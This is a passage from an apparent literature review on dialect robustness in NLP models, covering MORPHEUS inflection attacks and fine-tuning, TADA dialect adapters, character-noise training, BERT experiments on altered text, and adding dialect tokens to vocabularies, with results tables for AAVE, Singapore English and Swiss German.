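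For CSE, Foo and Ng collected 80,000 posts from Reddit and HardwareZone, translated 400 of them into English themselves, and trained a translation model on those. They mention variable spelling as one difficulty. Particles are probably another, because Standard English has no single word for the "hor" that softens a remark, so a translator has to paraphrase it or leave it out. It seems that no one has tested whether translating CSE first would help another model with a task.

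### Fine-tuning on altered inflections

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, left the input alone and tried to make models tolerate unexpected word endings. Their program MORPHEUS, which they later used to attack BITE, looks for the endings that do the most damage:

1. It picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence.
2. For the first of these, it lists the other inflected forms with the same part of speech, usually fewer than five, and tries each one in the sentence.
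3. It keeps the form that most increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. It then moves to the next word with that change in place.
4. It stops as soon as the answer scores zero. If it reaches the end of the sentence first, it tries again from the other end.

In one example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model answered "2018" to the first version but predicted that the second had no answer.

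Running MORPHEUS on a whole training set would take too long, so Tan and colleagues counted how often each type of inflection appeared in the successful attacks and used those frequencies to choose random inflections for the training sentences. They made four altered copies of each example, then trained the models further on the copies and the originals. The models were SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that learns to predict hidden runs of words, and an English-to-French translation model. The table gives each model's scores out of 100 on unaltered text and after a fresh MORPHEUS attack on that model.

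| Test | Before further training | After one pass | After four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 88.5 → 69.5 | 86.8 → 82.8 | 86.2 → 82.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 87.7 → 73.3 | 86.0 → 82.4 | 87.1 → 84.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 43.2 → 20.6 | 39.8 → 31.4 | 40.6 → 30.8 |

On answerable questions, one pass reduced the drop in score from 19 points to 4 and lowered the score on unaltered text by less than 2 points. Translation improved less and lost more on unaltered text. The results may be slightly too favorable, because the frequencies came from attacks on the same questions and sentences that Tan and colleagues used for testing.

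These results are weak evidence about AAVE or CSE. When Tan and colleagues asked native US English speakers to judge altered questions, the judges thought a native speaker could have written only 11.6% of them. They attributed 42.8% to experienced second-language speakers and 13.8% to no human. Random inflections also did much less harm than the ones MORPHEUS chose, lowering SpanBERT's score on answerable questions by under 4 points, compared with 19.

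Later work has sometimes treated such altered text as dialect. *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English* (2025) credits BITE with improving results for African American English on SQuAD and MultiNLI, but those tests used Standard English whose inflections MORPHEUS had altered.

### Training on rule-generated dialect

Multi-VALUE can rewrite training examples as well as test questions. A developer can train a model on both the original examples and their dialect versions, but has to repeat this for every task. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) looked for a method that needs only one round of training per dialect.

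They used an adapter, a set of small extra layers inserted between the layers of a finished model. Their adapter for RoBERTa has 895,000 parameters, compared with about 110 million in the model itself, which stays fixed. They took 1,000 Standard English sentences, had Multi-VALUE rewrite them in a dialect, and trained the adapter to make the two versions look alike inside the model. Most of the work is done by one term of the training objective:

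$$L_{\mathrm{seq}} = \lVert \mathbf{c}_{\mathrm{standard}} - \mathbf{c}_{\mathrm{dialect}} \rVert_2$$

Here **c** is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a whole sentence, so the term shrinks as the two representations get closer. A second term, which compares the sentences in more detail, added only 0.3 points to the average score on AAVE. Developers can then combine the trained dialect adapter with a separate adapter for any task, and the task adapter needs only Standard English examples.

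Held and colleagues tested the method on seven GLUE tasks rewritten by Multi-VALUE. One of them, CoLA, asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. Its labels presumably still record whether the original sentence was acceptable in Standard English, so a model could lose points for rejecting a rewritten sentence such as "He nice". The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores without CoLA.

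| Training | Test text | Average, seven tasks | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Standard English | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| Standard English | AAVE | 74.7 | 84.8 |
| Standard English, plus dialect adapter | AAVE | 77.5 | 85.5 |
| Task examples including AAVE versions | AAVE | 80.8 | 87.5 |
| Standard English | CSE | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| Standard English, plus dialect adapter | CSE | 74.8 | 83.9 |

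CoLA accounts for most of the apparent gap. Without it, AAVE scores are 2.9 points below Standard English instead of 8.8, and CSE scores are 4.9 points below instead of 12.6. The dialect adapter closed about a quarter of each remaining gap. It raised the seven-task average for Indian and Nigerian English by less than half a point.

Training on AAVE versions of the task examples seems to close nearly the whole gap, since the resulting model's score of 87.5 on AAVE is close to the ordinary model's score on Standard English. But Held and colleagues do not report the new model's score on Standard English, which the additional examples may also have raised. On RTE, a small and noisy test, the new model scored higher on AAVE than the ordinary model did on Standard English.

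A bigger problem is that the same Multi-VALUE rules produced both the training text and the test text, so a model can learn the rules and still have trouble with what speakers write. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) reports that the rules alter over 88% of test items on average for every dialect examined except Chicano English, and nearly all of them for Colloquial Singapore English (CSE).

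The reasoning tests on AAVE suggest this is a real risk. The researchers inserted AAVE features into the Standard problems by rule, and accuracy generally fell as they added more. Even the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy less than the problems AAVE speakers had written. The speakers also used wording that the rules don't cover, such as "wrap it up" where the Standard problem had "encode the answer". Held and colleagues say they are unsure how their method would handle the changes of topic and style that come with natural dialect.

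Researchers still use these rules partly because they lack a better alternative. The 2025 work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the text it receives in use, tested its method on Multi-VALUE text because DialectBench, a large collection of dialect tests, has few tasks for English dialects.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used natural AAVE from tweets and found that six open-weight language models favoured Standard English even when the user was writing in AAVE. The study countered this with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs and requires no training. Steering worked better than prompt instructions or fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters. But the study measured which dialect the models preferred, so its results do not show whether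 steering would make AAVE easier for them to interpret.

### Training on misspelled text

Character noise prepares a model for spellings such as "tryna" by putting random misspellings in its training text. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, Aepli and Sennrich (2021) deleted, replaced or inserted one letter in 10–15% of the words in each training sentence, so "This is a short example" might become "This ius a short example".

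They fine-tuned a German BERT to label parts of speech in standard German and tested it on Swiss German:

| Further pretraining | No noise in task training | Noise in task training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| Swiss German text | 72.1% | 82.1% |
| Standard German text | 52.1% | 71.1% |
| Standard German text with noise | 53.9% | 70.5% |

Adding noise to the task training data helped as much as further pretraining on real Swiss German. But adding noise to the pretraining text, from which BERT learns to predict hidden words, raised accuracy by less than 2 points. Since a model's perplexity depends on pretraining, adding noise may do little to lower it.

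The gain seems to come from correcting the model's tendency, without noise, to label any unfamiliar word as a name or a foreign word. For example, "d" means "the" in Swiss German, but the model had seen it only as a French word and labelled it as foreign. With noise, the model relied more on the surrounding words.

Aepli and Sennrich also varied only the tokenization, splitting the same word in different ways at random during training. With multilingual BERT, this raised accuracy on Swiss German from 73.1% to 76.5%, while adding misspellings raised it to 77.1% and doing both raised it to 78.1%. Varying the splits therefore gave most of the benefit of misspellings, at least for this task.

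Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, used much more noise, up to one altered letter in every word. Their main task was to identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, from a short request. Adding the heaviest noise to several copies of the training data raised accuracy from 74.9% to 95.3% on Swiss German and from 98.2% to 99.0% on standard German, so the gap fell from 23 points to 4. Accuracy on Neapolitan rose from 79.9% to 91.0%, while accuracy on standard Italian fell by about a point.

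Noise did not help them identify the topic of Moldavian news or the sentiment of Latin American tweets. Requests often depend on one keyword, which a model can miss if the spelling differs slightly. German BERT splits "sonnig" ("sunny") into "sonn" and "ig", but the Swiss "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig". Noise helps in such cases, but not when the dialect uses a different word, as with German "Alarm" and Swiss "Wecker". By the same reasoning, it might help with "tryna" or "oso" but not with "kiasu". Neither team tested an English dialect.

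#### What BERT can learn from altered text

A later experiment used English and predicted hidden words, which makes it more relevant to perplexity. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, trained the cased BERT-base on each kind of text, and measured how many hidden tokens it guessed correctly. They hid only words that all nine methods changed. On unaltered text, BERT got 58.8% right before any further training. These are five of the nine results:

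| Change to the text | Before training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar consonants swapped ("boots" → "poodz") | 2.6% | 3.4% | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| Words split into single letters | 5.4% | 12.2% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Inflectional endings dropped ("boots" → "boot") | 1.5% | 32.3% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Words replaced by narrower terms ("boot" → "buskin") | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
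| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.2% | 2.6% | 19.1% | 29.6% |

BERT learned to expect missing endings from only 264 sentences, so models may need little training text to handle this feature of AAVE and CSE, even without preprocessing like BITE. Real speakers drop only some endings, though, and that pattern is harder to learn than one that applies to every word. BERT needed far more text to learn new words and meanings, but then improved quickly, so it may also learn loanwords like "kiasu" if enough text contains them.

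BERT's results on changed spellings improved least between the medium and large samples, and Srivastava and Chiang conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem. They blame the tokenizer, which keeps "coffee" whole but splits "cofee" into "co", "fe" and "e". Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because they trained with LoRA and kept most of BERT fixed, including its token embeddings, so training could not update the embedding of a piece like "fe". Ordinary further training, which Lent and colleagues used on Singlish messages, can update these embeddings. Each result also comes from a single run, and swapping consonants throughout a text alters spelling much more than either dialect does.

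Models that build words from letters, such as CharacterBERT and CANINE, might handle spelling better. Srivastava and Chiang left them out because these models can't fill in masked words without modification, which also makes their pseudo-perplexity hard to compare with BERT's.

### Adding dialect words to the vocabulary

Developers can also give dialect words their own tokens after a model has been trained. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) describe this as three decisions: which tokens to add, what initial values to give their embeddings, and which parameters to train afterwards.

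New tokens are usually chosen by frequency, by continuing byte-pair encoding on text in the new language. A simple way to initialize each new token's embedding is to average the embeddings of its old pieces. Further training then adjusts these embeddings, and in Mehta and colleagues' experiments it changed only the token embeddings.

Mehta and colleagues prefer to add words to the vocabulary that the model can already recognise from their pieces. Language models often reassemble a split word in their early layers. In one example, a model received "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la", and had assembled "Lay" by the first layer and the whole name by the fifth. To detect this, the researchers copy the model's activations for the last piece into a prompt for repeating a word. If the model produces the whole word, they add it and derive its starting numbers from the activations. Their own method, FragMend,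 does the same for parts of words. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, deriving starting numbers from activations gave scores about 20 points higher than simpler methods did.

They tested 14 languages, including English but neither AAVE nor CSE, and used only left-to-right models. The languages that benefit most are split into far more tokens than any English dialect. Odia, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. By the earlier estimate, BERT's tokenizer produces only 1.16 tokens per word on the CSE posts, so shorter texts would help only a little.

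For AAVE and CSE, the benefit would have to come from better predictions. If "tryna" appeared often enough in the novels BERT was trained on for the model to reassemble it from its pieces, a new token could start with a useful embedding, but BERT would also have less need of it. If "kiasu" almost never appeared in the training text, BERT probably has no internal representation of it to copy, and the average of its pieces' embeddings would be a poor guess at its meaning. The new token's embedding would then have to be learned from dialect text, as Meister and colleagues' results for Tamil suggest, and this would require a good deal of text.

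SingBERT's developers added tokens from local forums, but they also trained the model on those forums. Repeating that training with BERT's original vocabulary would separate the effect of the new tokens from the effect of the forum text.
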